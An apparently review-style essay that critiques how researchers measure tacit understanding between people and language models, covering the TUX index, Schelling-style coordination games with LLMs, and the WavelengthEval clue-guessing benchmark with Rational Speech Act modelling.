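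The best answer that takes no account of the individual is the median of what people say. Moving a fixed answer slightly to the right takes it further from everyone on its left and closer, by the same amount, to everyone on its right, so the average score rises as long as more people are on the right. It stops rising when the two sides are equal, at the median. If five people place "beach" at 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, answering 0.7 every time scores 0.82 on average, while answering 0.5 scores 0.74. An agent that gave the median on every item would use no information about any individual, so another agent has to score higher than that to support a claim that it understands a particular person. Li and colleagues report neither this score nor the one for the midpoint.

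Another simple baseline would be to merge their pool of agents into one that answers each item with the mean of all the agents' placements. The merged agent can't score lower than the pool average of 0.6507, which is the average of the agents' separate scores, and it scores higher whenever a human's answer falls between the agents' answers. If two agents answer 0.4 and 0.6 and the human answers 0.5, each agent scores 0.9 and the merged one scores 1. If the human answers 0.8, the two agents score 0.6 and 0.8, and the merged one scores their average, 0.7. Averaging might therefore raise the score as much as matching by personality did, without requiring a survey of the human.

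Li and colleagues never call 0.667 a high score. Their claim rests on the gap between matched and unmatched agents, which they describe as modest, and a gap can be real whether the scores are high or low. But calling the score an "index" encourages people to read it as a degree of understanding, and it can't currently be interpreted that way. The claim about the gap needs a separate test.

### Good matches and easy people

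Personality could predict TUX because some pairs suit each other, as the hypothesis requires, or because some people are easy to match and would score well with almost any agent.

The main regressions cannot separate these, because they use gaps between the human's and the agent's scores. Suppose nearly all the agents describe themselves as fairly outgoing, with an extraversion of about 4 out of 5. A human at 4 then has a gap near zero with almost every agent, and a human at 2 has a gap of about 2, so the gap in effect measures only how outgoing the human is. If outgoing humans tend to give the same answers as language models, a smaller gap will go with a higher TUX even though no agent suits one human better than another.

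Some of the weights are hard to explain if similarity is what counts. As expected, the score falls as pairs differ more in extraversion (−0.13) and narcissism (−0.09). But it rises slightly as they differ more in openness (+0.04), conscientiousness (+0.01) and spontaneous decision-making (+0.03). The paper marks all five weights as statistically significant, but almost any weight will look significant across at least 48,200 pairs (241 humans and 200 agents), in which the same humans appear repeatedly.

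An appendix to the paper comes closer to settling the matter. Li and colleagues entered the human's traits and the agent's traits separately and then added products, such as the human's extraversion times the agent's. The products are where a benefit from being alike should appear. If agreement falls with the squared difference between a human trait h and an agent trait a, then

−(h − a)² = 2ha − h² − a²,

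and the only part that depends on the particular pairing is 2ha. On all the items answered, the separate traits and the human's confidence gave an R² of 0.1804. Adding all the products raised it to 0.1835, a gain of about 0.3 percentage points.

The weights are just as uneven. In the full model, the human's extraversion had a weight of 0.23, the agent's −0.01, and the product of the two 0.05. For rational ability, the product's weight was slightly negative. So the models mostly explain which humans are easy to match. The comparison between language models supports this. Traits and confidence predicted TUX best for Qwen2.5-7B, with an R² of 0.25 on the core items, although matching by personality helped least with that model.

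Li and colleagues treat the appendix as a diagnostic and consider the gaps a more direct test of their hypothesis. The comparison of matched agents with the pool is a better defence, because it compares each human's matched agent with the pool's average for that same human. People who are easy to match therefore raise both sides equally and cannot create a gap.

That comparison has a weakness. Some of the invented profiles may be eccentric, with personalities unlike any participant's and odd placements. These agents would never be a human's nearest match, but their low scores would still reduce the pool average. The matched agents would then beat the pool even if they all gave the same sensible answers to everybody. A stricter control would pair each human with the agent matched to somebody else. If those agents also scored 0.6670, the matching would have made no difference. Agents' own traits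 had small weights in the regressions, so the effect of eccentric profiles is probably small, but the gap between the matched agents and the pool is small enough that this effect might still explain it.

### Items that resemble personality questions

The gain from matching varied widely across items. It was greatest for bungee jumping (0.0757), public speaking on the scale from uncomfortable to energizing (0.0751) and a surprise party on the scale from overwhelming to delightful (0.0718), or around 15 slider points each. Bungee jumping is the only core item of the three. Its gain, averaged over the six core items, contributes about 0.0126 of the 0.0163 core gap, or roughly three-quarters. The other five core items had an average gain of less than one slider point each.

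All three items measure how much somebody enjoys excitement or attention, which is close to what a personality survey measures. By a rough count, half of the 22 items are about what a person would do or feel, such as when they leave a party or how they handle deadlines, and two are explicitly about "your music taste" and "texting style". Participants had already rated how outgoing and sociable they are in the survey, so it is unsurprising that their ratings correlate with staying late at a large party. The same is true of a language model that fills in both forms in character.

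The paper's diagnostics support this reading. When Li and colleagues predicted people's personalities from their placements, the 22 items explained 43% of the variation in human extraversion, so the items work rather well as an informal personality test. When they predicted agreement on single items from the differences between human and agent, R² was about 0.16 for a large party and for a surprise party, but below 0.03 for "neighbor" and "beach". Placing "beach" between calm and crowded is the core item that most clearly concerns how a person pictures a thing, and personality explained almost none of the variation in agreement on it.

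A personality survey may be the wrong instrument for such items, because whether someone pictures a beach as empty probably depends on the beaches they know. Li and colleagues suggest that better descriptions of people would include lived experience, cultural background, taste and familiarity with the subject. Other researchers have built agents' profiles from interviews with real people, so those agents at least have a real person's past to draw on.

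Matching also made more difference on items where the agents disagreed with each other (a correlation of 0.46), but the link with disagreement among humans was weak and not statistically significant. Li and colleagues recommend choosing items on which agents give varied interpretations, because if every agent places "beach" at 0.6, the matched agent cannot beat the pool. Choosing items this way would widen the gap between the matched agent and the pool, but it could also fill the test with questions of temperament, where an invented personality gives the model a basis for varying its answers. None of the 22 items involves judging a piece of work, which is where the manager's unstated standard matters.

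### What each side thought it was doing

The humans and the agents received different instructions. Li and colleagues told the humans that a like-minded peer had already chosen a target on each scale, and asked them to estimate where that peer would put the pointer. The peer did not exist. The agents had to place each cue according to their own personality, experiences and perspective. A high TUX therefore means that an agent's own view is close to a human's guess about that peer's view.

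Li and colleagues explain that they wanted the humans to think more carefully. Most people asked to imagine the view of a "like-minded" person will presumably consult their own, but some will not. A woman who knows that she is unusual in finding beaches calm may decide that even a like-minded person would say "crowded". For "your music taste", it isn't clear whether she should describe her own taste or the peer's. The researchers could measure the effect of the instruction by giving half of a new group of humans the agents' version and comparing the two sets of placements.

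The task may at least have drawn on intuition, as a test of tacit judgement should. Afterwards, participants rated their decision-making as more intuitive than in the first survey (up 0.58 on the five-point scale) and less avoidant (down 0.53). But the two surveys worded their questions slightly differently, and Li and colleagues do not offer the change as evidence for TUX.

A more basic difficulty is that the agents knew nothing about the humans the researchers scored them against. An agent placed its 22 cues, and a program later compared those placements with the answers of 241 strangers. Two people who have never met may love the same obscure films without either understanding the other. Of the three colleagues who might have helped with the manager's letter, TUX can detect the one who shares her standard, but not the one who disagrees with her and still knows exactly what she will object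 to.

Li and colleagues define tacit understanding as alignment without communication, so by their definition this is not a defect. Similarity is also useful in practice, because an assistant whose first impressions are close to the user's will need fewer corrections. The objection applies when someone treats a high TUX as evidence that an agent has inferred something about a person, because the agents had no information from which to infer it. To test for inference, one could give the agent a few facts about the human before it answers and compare its placements with those it makes without them.

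### How well another person would do

The study also lacks a human baseline. Li and colleagues want to compare understanding between people with understanding between people and AI, but they report only the latter. The agents would be better matches than the average stranger if two participants picked at random had a TUX of 0.60 with each other, and far worse matches than people with similar personalities if such pairs reached 0.80. Human pairs can play on spectra of this kind, as in the experiment *Learning to communicate a shared wavelength*, where one person gives clues and another guesses.

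A first answer would need no new data. Nearly all of the 241 people placed the same six cues, so the researchers could score up to 28,920 human pairs, and they could match people by personality as they matched agents.

Even a favourable result would need careful interpretation, because an agent could outscore most strangers by giving the answer typical of the population. The median answer always scores at least as well, on average, as a randomly chosen person from the same group. With evenly spread answers, for example, two people score 0.667 with each other on average, while the median scores 0.75. TUX combines agreement due to consensus with agreement specific to the person, so it does not show how much of each there is.

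Also, nobody placed the cues twice. People are not perfectly consistent, and a 200-point slider leaves plenty of room for their answers to vary. If someone who repeats the task a week later lands 20 points away from their earlier answers on average, their TUX with themselves is 0.90. If they land 60 points away, it is 0.70, and an agent at 0.667 has almost no room to improve. This limit is the noise ceiling, the highest score a test allows given how far people disagree with their own earlier answers. Without it, nobody can tell how much the agents could improve on 0.667. A second session would also show whether confident people hold extreme views or just use the slider imprecisely.

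Li and colleagues acknowledge that people answered different sets of items, that a single type of task cannot cover all of tacit understanding, and that the correlations do not show that any trait causes agreement. They are making the agents' profiles, the agents' answers and the task materials public, and intend to release the human data separately, without identifying details. Building the merged agent requires only the agents' answers, but scoring it requires the human placements, as do the midpoint, the median and the human pairs.

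The human placements would also allow a more direct test of matching. A researcher could pick each person's agent by how closely it agrees with them on half of their items, then score it on the other half. If that agent beat the median on the second half, then some people and agents would share a way of placing things that carries over from one cue to the next. This test would need neither the personality survey nor the assumption that people with similar temperaments see beaches in the same way.

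## The view that alignment is coordination without communication

Suppose two people each choose a whole number from 1 to 100 without speaking, and both win a prize if the numbers match. If they choose at random, they have a 1 in 100 chance of winning. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses this game to introduce focal points, the options that stand out in Schelling's theory. Real players often choose 1, 50 or 100, which gives them a fair chance of matching. On this view of alignment, an AI partner grasps what counts for a person if it can choose what the person chooses without communicating, when each expects the other to be trying to match.

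Matching in this way is different from having the same tastes. Suppose Anna and Ben both have 37 as their favourite number. If someone asks for their favourites, they agree. If each has to match a stranger, both drop 37, because neither has any reason to think the other would choose it. If Anna then says 1 and Ben says 100, they fail to match despite sharing a favourite. Carla, whose favourite is 82, may well match Anna by choosing 1. Anna's choice depends on what she expects Carla to choose, which depends on what Carla expects of Anna. The TUX study had only half of this structure, because the humans estimated how a like-minded peer would answer, while the agents answered without considering anyone else.

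### Pick, guess and coordinate

An experiment that used only the matching game could not tell why two players matched. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, dealt with this by varying the instruction. Around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham answered multiple-choice questions, 14 in each city, under three instructions:

- "pick": choose an option, with no partner to think about;
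- "guess": guess which option another participant, paired with you at random, would choose;
- "coordinate": choose the same option as a partner who is also trying to choose the same as you.

One of the Nottingham questions lists five things to win: champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. When people picked for themselves, their choices varied with taste, but when they guessed what others would pick or tried to coordinate, the great majority said money. A participant who picks chocolate and guesses money knows that other people's preferences differ from hers. If she had only coordinated, we could not tell whether "money" was her own preference, her prediction of other people's or the answer two strangers could most easily agree on.

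A guesser tries to match a partner who isn't trying to match anyone, while coordinators know that they share an aim. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, this makes little difference, because coordinators predict what their partner is inclined to choose before thinking about it. Team reasoning, the rival theory, says that each player asks which way of choosing would work best if both used it. Given four similar objects and one odd one, a team reasoner may choose the odd one even if nobody likes it. Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments, one of which strongly supported team reasoning while the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. People can therefore reach a focal point in more than one way, and learning to predict preferences gives a model only one of them.

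### Counting matches

The coordination index, CI, is the chance that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If n players answer a question and mⱼ of them choose option j, then

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose 50 players split 30, 10, 5 and 5 over four options. There are 50 × 49 = 2,450 ways to draw a first and a second player. Both players chose the most popular option in 30 × 29 = 870 of these draws, the second most popular in 10 × 9 = 90, and each of the other two in 5 × 4 = 20. That makes 1,000 matches, so the index is 1,000/2,450, or 0.41.

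Players who choose at random match a quarter of the time with four options and a fifth of the time with five. To make questions comparable, researchers multiply the index by the number of options. In the example, this normalized index is 4 × 0.408 = 1.63, so the players match 1.63 times as often as they would by choosing at random. A score of 1 equals chance, and the maximum is the number of options. Both versions of the index depend only on how concentrated a group's answers are, so 30 votes for money count the same as 30 votes for chocolate.

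### How much of the models' agreement is coordination

Aharon and colleagues put the same 28 questions to more than 20 language models. They ran each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders. The main analysis pools seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, whose weights anyone can download and which are now well behind the best models available. When told to "pick", these models agreed with each other more than people did in either Amsterdam or Nottingham. When told to guess or coordinate, they agreed roughly as much as the Amsterdam participants but clearly less than those in Nottingham.

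An appendix gives the average normalized index within the Llama and Qwen families. The last two columns of the table show results for the same models when the prompt mentions the participants' city.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, "culture" prompt | Qwen, "culture" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
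| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

People's own picks agreed barely more than random choices would, but their agreement rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham when they had to coordinate. In Amsterdam most of the rise came between guessing and coordinating, as team reasoning predicts. In Nottingham most of it came between picking and guessing, which fits cognitive hierarchy theory. The Llama models started far higher and rose by only 0.22 and 0.29, and the Qwen models rose by 0.15 in each city. Most of the models' agreement therefore existed before anyone asked them to match, so a matching game makes their similarity look like skill at coordinating.

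In the family averages for Nottingham, the Llama models coordinated better with each other (2.50) than people did (2.18), although the paper's commentary on the separate families still puts people ahead. Part of the models' deficit in the pooled analysis probably arises because models from different families tend to respond differently.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) separates similarity from coordination more directly. It adapts a design from *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994), with open-ended questions such as naming a letter or a city, and adds a condition that rewards players for giving different answers. All 16 language models agreed with copies of themselves more than people agreed with each other, even when no reward depended on their answers. With a reward for matching, the models reached 72% agreement and people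 31%. With a reward for differing, the models still gave the same answer 27% of the time, against 3.5% for people. Both groups adjusted to the reward, so the models were not merely repeating their habits, but the similarity that helped them match also made it hard for them to give different answers.

The same asymmetry appears in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, in which Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told copies of one model that they were playing against the same model. Each game had a payoff table and a single round. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst outcome on which independent players might reasonably settle. Several small models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions, though they had positive scores in games that reward matching. A more capable model, GPT-5.6 Luna, overcame this and scored at least 0.86 in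 the game that required different actions. But the players in both studies were copies of one another or fellow models, an advantage that a person working with an assistant does not have.

More deliberation did not help the models in the study by Aharon and colleagues. GPT-oss-120B has low, medium and high reasoning settings, and the higher ones sometimes made its coordination worse. The written reasoning often grew more elaborate but ended in an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled.

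The researchers also compared the kinds of option that people and GPT-oss-120B favoured. They used four properties from earlier work on focal points:

- uniqueness, when an option is the only one that has some property;
- uniqueness complement, when it is the only one that lacks a property the others have;
- centrality, when the other options lie evenly around it;
- extremeness, when it has the most or the least of something.

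In Nottingham people drew on all of these except the second, while the model concentrated on central options. In Amsterdam, where the model did better, its choices were more evenly spread. The classification is uncertain because another language model, GPT-5.2, assigned the answers to the four groups and could put one answer in several. Still, it suggests one reason the model had trouble in Nottingham. The list of options is enough to show which ones are central, but the appeal of an option such as Saturday night depends on how people live.

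### Matching models and matching people

One Nottingham question offers a choice of Saturday night, Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Whether told to guess or to coordinate, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two of the options. With the "culture" prompt, the models were told that they and their partner were both from Nottingham and were asked what a person from there would like. They then chose Saturday night almost every time, and their normalized index for coordinating rose to 4.74 out of a possible 5. Across all the questions, this prompt raised agreement within both model families above the human level in both cities.

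However, the "culture" prompt introduced both a city and a human partner. Under the standard prompt, the researchers told the models that their partner was "another LLM", so a model that chose the first option on the list may have been making a sensible guess about what another model would choose. A third prompt, with a human partner from no particular place, would show how much the city adds. Ballestero and colleagues found that telling a model it was facing "another person" changed its written reasoning a good deal but its results little on average, so the mention of a human may not account for much of the gain.

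A more serious difficulty is that models can agree closely with each other without agreeing with people. Another Nottingham question offers Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people who were trying to coordinate chose Florida, and their normalized index was 2.88. When Aharon and colleagues advised the models to choose the option most unlike the others, the models reached 2.86. The paper describes the two scores as nearly identical, but the models had chosen Ontario, the only Canadian province. The same advice raised the models' index on the question about prizes from 2.71 to 3.25 because they converged on "win nothing", so a person who said "money" would have matched almost none of them.

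A measure of coordination between people and models has to draw one player from each group. If pⱼ is the share of people who choose option j and qⱼ the share of model answers that do, the chance of a match is

X = Σ pⱼqⱼ,

and multiplying by the number of options normalizes it as before. Suppose people split 30, 10, 5 and 5 over four options, and 50 model answers split 5, 30, 10 and 5 over the same four. Each group has an index of 0.41 on its own. Between the groups, the chance of a match is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.21, or 0.84 when normalized. Either side would do better with a partner who chose at random.

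Aharon and colleagues do not report this cross-population index. The closest result is in their appendices, where they pooled answers from people and GPT-oss-120B and compared the normalized index for the pool with the one for people alone. Under the instruction to coordinate, the pooled index was lower by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham with the standard prompt, and by 0.09 and 0.49 with the "culture" prompt.

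These falls understate the problem, because the pooled index also counts pairs of model answers, which often agree. If half of the mixed answers come from people, about a quarter of all pairs consist of two people, a quarter of two model answers and half of one of each. Writing P for the pooled index, H for the people's and M for the model's, all normalized,

P = (H + M + 2X)/4, so X = 2P − (H + M)/2.

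For Nottingham with the standard prompt, H is 2.18 and P is 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. If GPT-oss-120B agreed with itself about as much as the Llama and Qwen models agreed within their families, M was about 2.3 and X about 0.4. Even if the model had answered at random, with M at 1, X could not have been much above 1. Under the first assumption, X was about 0.7 for Amsterdam. With the "culture" prompt, the estimates rise to about 1.0 in Nottingham and 1.2 in Amsterdam, compared with 2.18 and 1.85 between two people.

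These figures are rough, and a single model probably agrees with itself more than a family does, which would make X even lower. They suggest that the prompt moved the model's answers towards people's, but that it still matched them little more often than a random choice would. One reason may be that the model sometimes drew on the wrong piece of local culture. When offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to guess 2000. Without the prompt, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number of the five. With the prompt, GPT-oss-120B on its highest reasoning setting often chose 1978, when the football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

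Aharon and colleagues have better evidence about people from a second game, the Bargaining Table. Two players each own a square on a nine-by-nine board, which also holds several discs worth different numbers of points. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player receives its value. Otherwise, both lose a fifth of its value. The players need to agree, but each prefers an agreement that gives them more points.

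The researchers paired a language model's choices with those of 93 university students, recorded for a study published in 2020. Pairs of students earned an average of 51.5 points over the set of games. A student paired with the model earned about 61, whichever side the model took, so the model coordinated with students better than they did with each other. This doesn't require understanding the students, because a fixed rule that gives each disc to the nearer player scored higher still, with 65.6 on one side and 75.7 on the other. Distance seems to be the focal principle of the game, and anyone who notices it can coordinate well with strangers.

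The game also shows how a player's own reward can hide a failure to coordinate. With no special prompt, GPT-oss-20B and the larger GPT-oss-120B both earned about 28.5 points for themselves, but the students paired with the smaller model earned 18.8 and those paired with the larger one earned 32.0.

### A goal and a payoff

Ordinary evaluations rely on four supports: communication, feedback, a stated goal and a payoff. The matching game removes the first two. It keeps the goal and the payoff, because the instructions tell both players to coordinate and promise them points if they choose the same option. Without the goal, the instructions would only tell players to pick an option, and the game would measure similarity again, so the goal is part of what this view measures.

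Trying to match can also hide a person's standard, as when someone who finds beaches calm answers "crowded" to match a stranger. Suppose the manager and her assistant each choose one of four opening sentences for the rejection letter, and both earn a point if they choose the same one. She prefers "Your poster series stayed up in our office all week", but to match she chooses "Thank you for your application", the kind of sentence that made her draft cold. An assistant that also chooses it earns the point by ignoring her standard. In the question about prizes, the normalized index was 1.46 for people's picks and 4.33 when they coordinated, because their agreement on money hid most of the differences in taste that their picks had shown.

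Searching for a missing person is closer to a task in which only one side thinks about the other. Aharon and colleagues gave a model maps from 65 real incidents of missing hikers, each marked with the place where the search began, and asked for the most likely place to find the person. They tried four prompts that drew the model's attention to landmarks, paths and other salient features, and the best of these improved its guesses by only 11 metres on average. In the 36 cases that GPT-5.5 had classified as ending near such a feature, the same prompt reduced the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. But GPT-5.5 classified the cases after seeing where the hikers were found, so a rescue team could not know beforehand which cases these were. Knowing what stands out to people helps only when they have acted on it, and a judgement of a letter, plan or beach usually doesn't show whether they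 have.

A defender of coordination could reply that focal points need not be conventional. The couple in Schelling's department store might meet at the counter where they once had a memorable argument, a place no stranger would think of. All the experiments with the 28 questions pair people or models that have no history together, so the experiments can reveal only the focal points that strangers share. An assistant that had written letters with the manager for a year might predict that she would choose the sentence about the posters, and she might expect it to predict this. To test this, researchers could have her play the matching game with her assistant and with a copy of the same model that had never seen her letters. Any difference in how often she matched each of them would measure what she and her assistant had come to expect of each other.

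## The view that alignment is reading a person's meaning from one clue

Suppose the manager has a scale from cold (0) to warm (100), with a target at 20 that only she can see, and gives her assistant the clue "a birthday card from my dentist". An assistant that goes by tone will guess about 80, because the card has balloons on it and wishes her a wonderful day. One that has understood her complaint about the rejection letter will guess about 20, because the dentist's computer sends the same card to every patient. On this view, an AI partner shares a person's standards if it can find the point the person had in mind from one short clue.

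The test restores two of the four usual supports, a shared goal and a one-way channel for a single clue. In return, researchers get a right answer, which TUX lacks. Nobody can prove where a dentist's card belongs between cold and warm, but the target was at 20, so a guess of 25 is better than one of 80.

However, the score depends on both the manager's clue and her assistant's guess. If the clue would mislead anybody, a bad guess is weak evidence about the assistant. Researchers have to deal with poor clues, and how they do so affects whether the test measures one person's standards or everybody's.

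### A hundred problems and 708 people

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength?*, turned the game into a dataset called WavelengthEval. They chose 50 of the more than 200 pairs of opposites in the official card list and gave each pair two targets between 0 and 100, for 100 problems in total. They recruited 708 people in the United States through Prolific and collected the data in three steps.

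1. Participants wrote five clues for each problem, after thinking for at least 20 seconds, and the researchers added one of their own.
2. Fifteen people guessed the target from each clue, and the researchers kept the clue with the smallest average error.
3. Another 25 people guessed from the winning clue, which brought the total to 40 guesses per problem.

For a target of 70 on a scale from hot to cold, the candidate clues included "iced coffee", "refrigerator" and "coatless". The winner was "early winter", which people placed at 76.3 on average. For a target of 20 on a scale from messy food to clean food, "Big Mac" won with an average guess of 25.2.

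Language models then did two tasks. In the comprehension task, a model read the scale and the winning clue and guessed the target. In the production task, it read the scale and the target and wrote a clue of at most five words, which listeners used to guess the target. Qiu and colleagues tested Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, along with DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Each model either answered directly or reasoned step by step first.

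### Why the speaker didn't say something else

The researchers also combined the language models with the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, a mathematical account of how people understand more than words literally mean. In this model, a listener asks why the speaker chose these words over the others available. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) gives an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, in which the speaker can say only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

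1. A literal listener divides its belief evenly among the objects that fit the word. After "blue", it gives the blue square and the blue circle 0.5 each. After "circle", it gives the blue circle 1.
2. A speaker chooses each word in proportion to the chance that it leads the literal listener to the right object. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" both work half the time, so she says each with probability 0.5. For the blue circle, "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time, so she says "circle" with probability 0.67 and "blue" with probability 0.33.
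3. A pragmatic listener hears "blue" and works backwards. A speaker who means the square says "blue" with probability 0.5, and one who means the circle says it with probability 0.33. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.6 for the square and 0.4 for the circle.

The pragmatic listener favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". In symbols,

L₀(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) P(s)

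S₁(u | s) ∝ L₀(s | u)

L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) P(s),

where s is what the speaker means, u is what she says, and ∝ means "is proportional to". ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the words are true of s and 0 if they are not, and P(s) is how likely s was before anyone spoke. In the example all three objects were equally likely. A listener with a strong reason to expect the circle could still choose it.

In Wavelength, s is a position on the scale and u is a clue. Qiu and colleagues used the language model as the literal listener, and had it write an alternative clue for each position so that the pragmatic listener could compare the given clue with others.

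For production they used a variant that begins with the clues the model would write anyway:

S₁(u | s) ∝ S₀(u | s) × L₀(s | u).

Suppose the target is 60 on a scale from short to long, and the model would write "jeans" 60% of the time and "novella" 40%. If the literal listener gives position 60 a 5% chance after "jeans" and a 20% chance after "novella", multiplying the two probabilities for each clue gives 0.03 and 0.08, so the speaker now chooses "novella" 73% of the time. These probabilities are invented, but Qwen3 32B did write both clues. It wrote "jeans" when it answered directly, and people guessed 84.4 on average. With RSA it wrote "novella", and they guessed 49.0. When a person wrote the clue "Hollywood movie", they guessed 59.

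The manager's standard would matter at the first step of the model, in the literal listener's estimate of where she would place a dentist's card. If the listener is sure that the card belongs near 80, considering what else she could have said will barely change its guess. RSA explains how two people can infer more than the literal meaning from words they already understand in the same way, so it assumes much of what a test of tacit understanding is meant to measure.

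### Models that guess like the average person

The larger models did well as listeners. When people wrote the clues, the average human guess missed the target by 8.98 points, while Llama 3.3 70B missed by 8.54 and Qwen3 32B by 9.85. A listener that always answered 50 would miss by about 26 points if the targets were evenly spread, and the smallest Llama model did little better, missing by about 22. Averaging several people's guesses lets their errors partly cancel, so the best models are probably more accurate than a typical person guessing alone.

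The best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with the average human guesses, but much of that correlation arises because the models and people were guessing the same targets. Targets spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 30, and an average miss of 9 points corresponds to errors with a standard deviation of about 11. If a model's errors were unrelated to people's, the correlation would still be roughly 30²/(30² + 11²), or 0.88. A correlation just above 0.9 is therefore mostly evidence that the model and people both guessed close to the target, and only weak evidence that the same clues misled them.

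RSA did not make the models significantly more accurate as listeners. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the models were overconfident, since a literal listener that assigns nearly all its probability to one position leaves the later steps little to adjust. Using alternative clues from a stronger or weaker model made little difference, which supports this explanation. Models that reasoned step by step also often compared alternatives without RSA.

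The same overconfidence appeared when the researchers compared the whole spread of guesses. Suppose 20 people place "soup" at 40 on a scale from snack to meal, another 20 place it at 80, and a model answers 60 every time. The averages are identical, but each of the model's guesses would have to move 20 points to match the people's. This average movement is the Wasserstein distance. For Qwen3 32B it was about 12 points even with step-by-step reasoning and RSA, and the models' guesses were generally more tightly bunched than people's.

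Qiu and colleagues regard this narrow range as a shortcoming, which it is if the model is meant to represent a population. But they compared many people with one model answering repeatedly, and one person answering 32 times would probably give a narrow range too. An assistant that works for a single manager should give a narrow range of answers, as long as they match what she means. In the soup example, the model's guess of 60 is wrong for all 40 people.

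RSA did help the models write clues. The table shows the average distance between guess and target for clues that Qwen3 32B wrote in four ways and for clues that people wrote.

| Listener | Direct | Direct with RSA | Step by step | Step by step with RSA | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.39 | 7.66 | 12.25 | 6.79 | 9.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.18 | 9.87 | 12.74 | 8.62 | 8.54 |
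| People | 15.48 | 11.92 | 14.23 | 11.61 | 8.98 |

Qwen3's best clues score better than people's when Qwen3 is the judge (6.79 against 9.85, where lower is better), but worse when people are the judges (11.61 against 8.98). Qwen3 inevitably scores these clues well because the method selects ones that it would interpret correctly. Language models have the same advantage with each other in matching games, and they also lose it when the partner is a person.

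### Scales on which people already agree

Qiu and colleagues chose their 50 pairs because they were "comparatively more commonsensical and less subjective" than the rest. For TUX, Li and colleagues instead looked for cues that could plausibly be placed at several points on a scale. Most WavelengthEval scales run between pairs like hot and cold, cheap and expensive, or square and round.

Two other features of the design favour the common reading. The instructions asked the models for a clue that would work for "an average person", and the human participants had very similar instructions. The researchers then kept whichever clue a group of fifteen strangers read most accurately. Most of the strangers would have put the dentist's card on the warm side, so the researchers would have replaced it with a clue such as "a limp handshake".

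These choices make sense for a test of language understanding because they stop a model from losing points over an odd clue. They also remove nearly everything that distinguishes one person's standards from another's. The near-human accuracy is good evidence that a model knows where most Americans would place early winter between hot and cold, but hardly any evidence that it could work out where a particular person would place something people disagree about.

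The more people differ in their judgements, the more a listener could gain from knowing the speaker. Suppose half the population places "philosophy" at 20 on a scale from useless to useful university subjects, and the other half places it at 80. Each speaker gives it as a clue for the position where she would put it. A listener who knows nothing about her will miss by 30 points on average with any answer from 20 to 80, while one who knows which half she belongs to can answer exactly. If everyone places "early winter" between 70 and 80, a listener who answers 75 never misses by more than 5 points, so knowing the speaker can reduce the error by at most 5 points.

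WavelengthEval includes that scale, as "useless major" to "useful major", along with others that require a value judgement, such as boring to exciting, or waste of time to good use of time. Researchers could check whether the 40 guesses vary more on these scales, but a wide spread might come from careless guessing as well as from different standards. To separate the two, they would need to have the same speaker give clues on many scales, and test whether a listener who has seen some of her clues interprets the rest better than a listener who has not.

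### Two players with a picture of each other

In the volume edited by Alon and colleagues, Morrison and colleagues propose using Wavelength to study mutual theory of mind. Their proposal depends on this kind of learning, because a person and an AI system would revise their understanding of each other as they play.

In their example, the AI system has a scale from underrated skill to overrated skill, with a target near the overrated end. It gives the clue "prompt engineering" (wording requests to a language model) because it assumes the human has never found this difficult. But the human has struggled with it, expects the AI to sympathize, and guesses near "underrated". The clue and the guess both make sense, but each player has misjudged what the other knows. When they see the target, they can notice the mistake and talk about it.

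That conversation needs the reveal, so the proposal restores feedback as well. Morrison and colleagues consider it the main advantage of Wavelength over other games. AI systems have had trouble playing Hanabi competently with people. Codenames, a game of one-word clues to groups of words, needs more players, which makes it hard to study a single pair. Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen, depends on tasks more than on knowledge, so it is harder to see whether the players have found common ground. In Taboo, players describe a word without using certain other words. Research has found that people do well at it with partners who share none of their knowledge, so success doesn't require understanding the partner.

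WavelengthEval, published later the same year, raises that last objection against Wavelength too. Its models had no information about the people who wrote the clues but still guessed about as well as people did. On scales like hot and cold, two teammates could score well all evening without learning anything about each other, so the proposal also depends on choosing scales on which people disagree.

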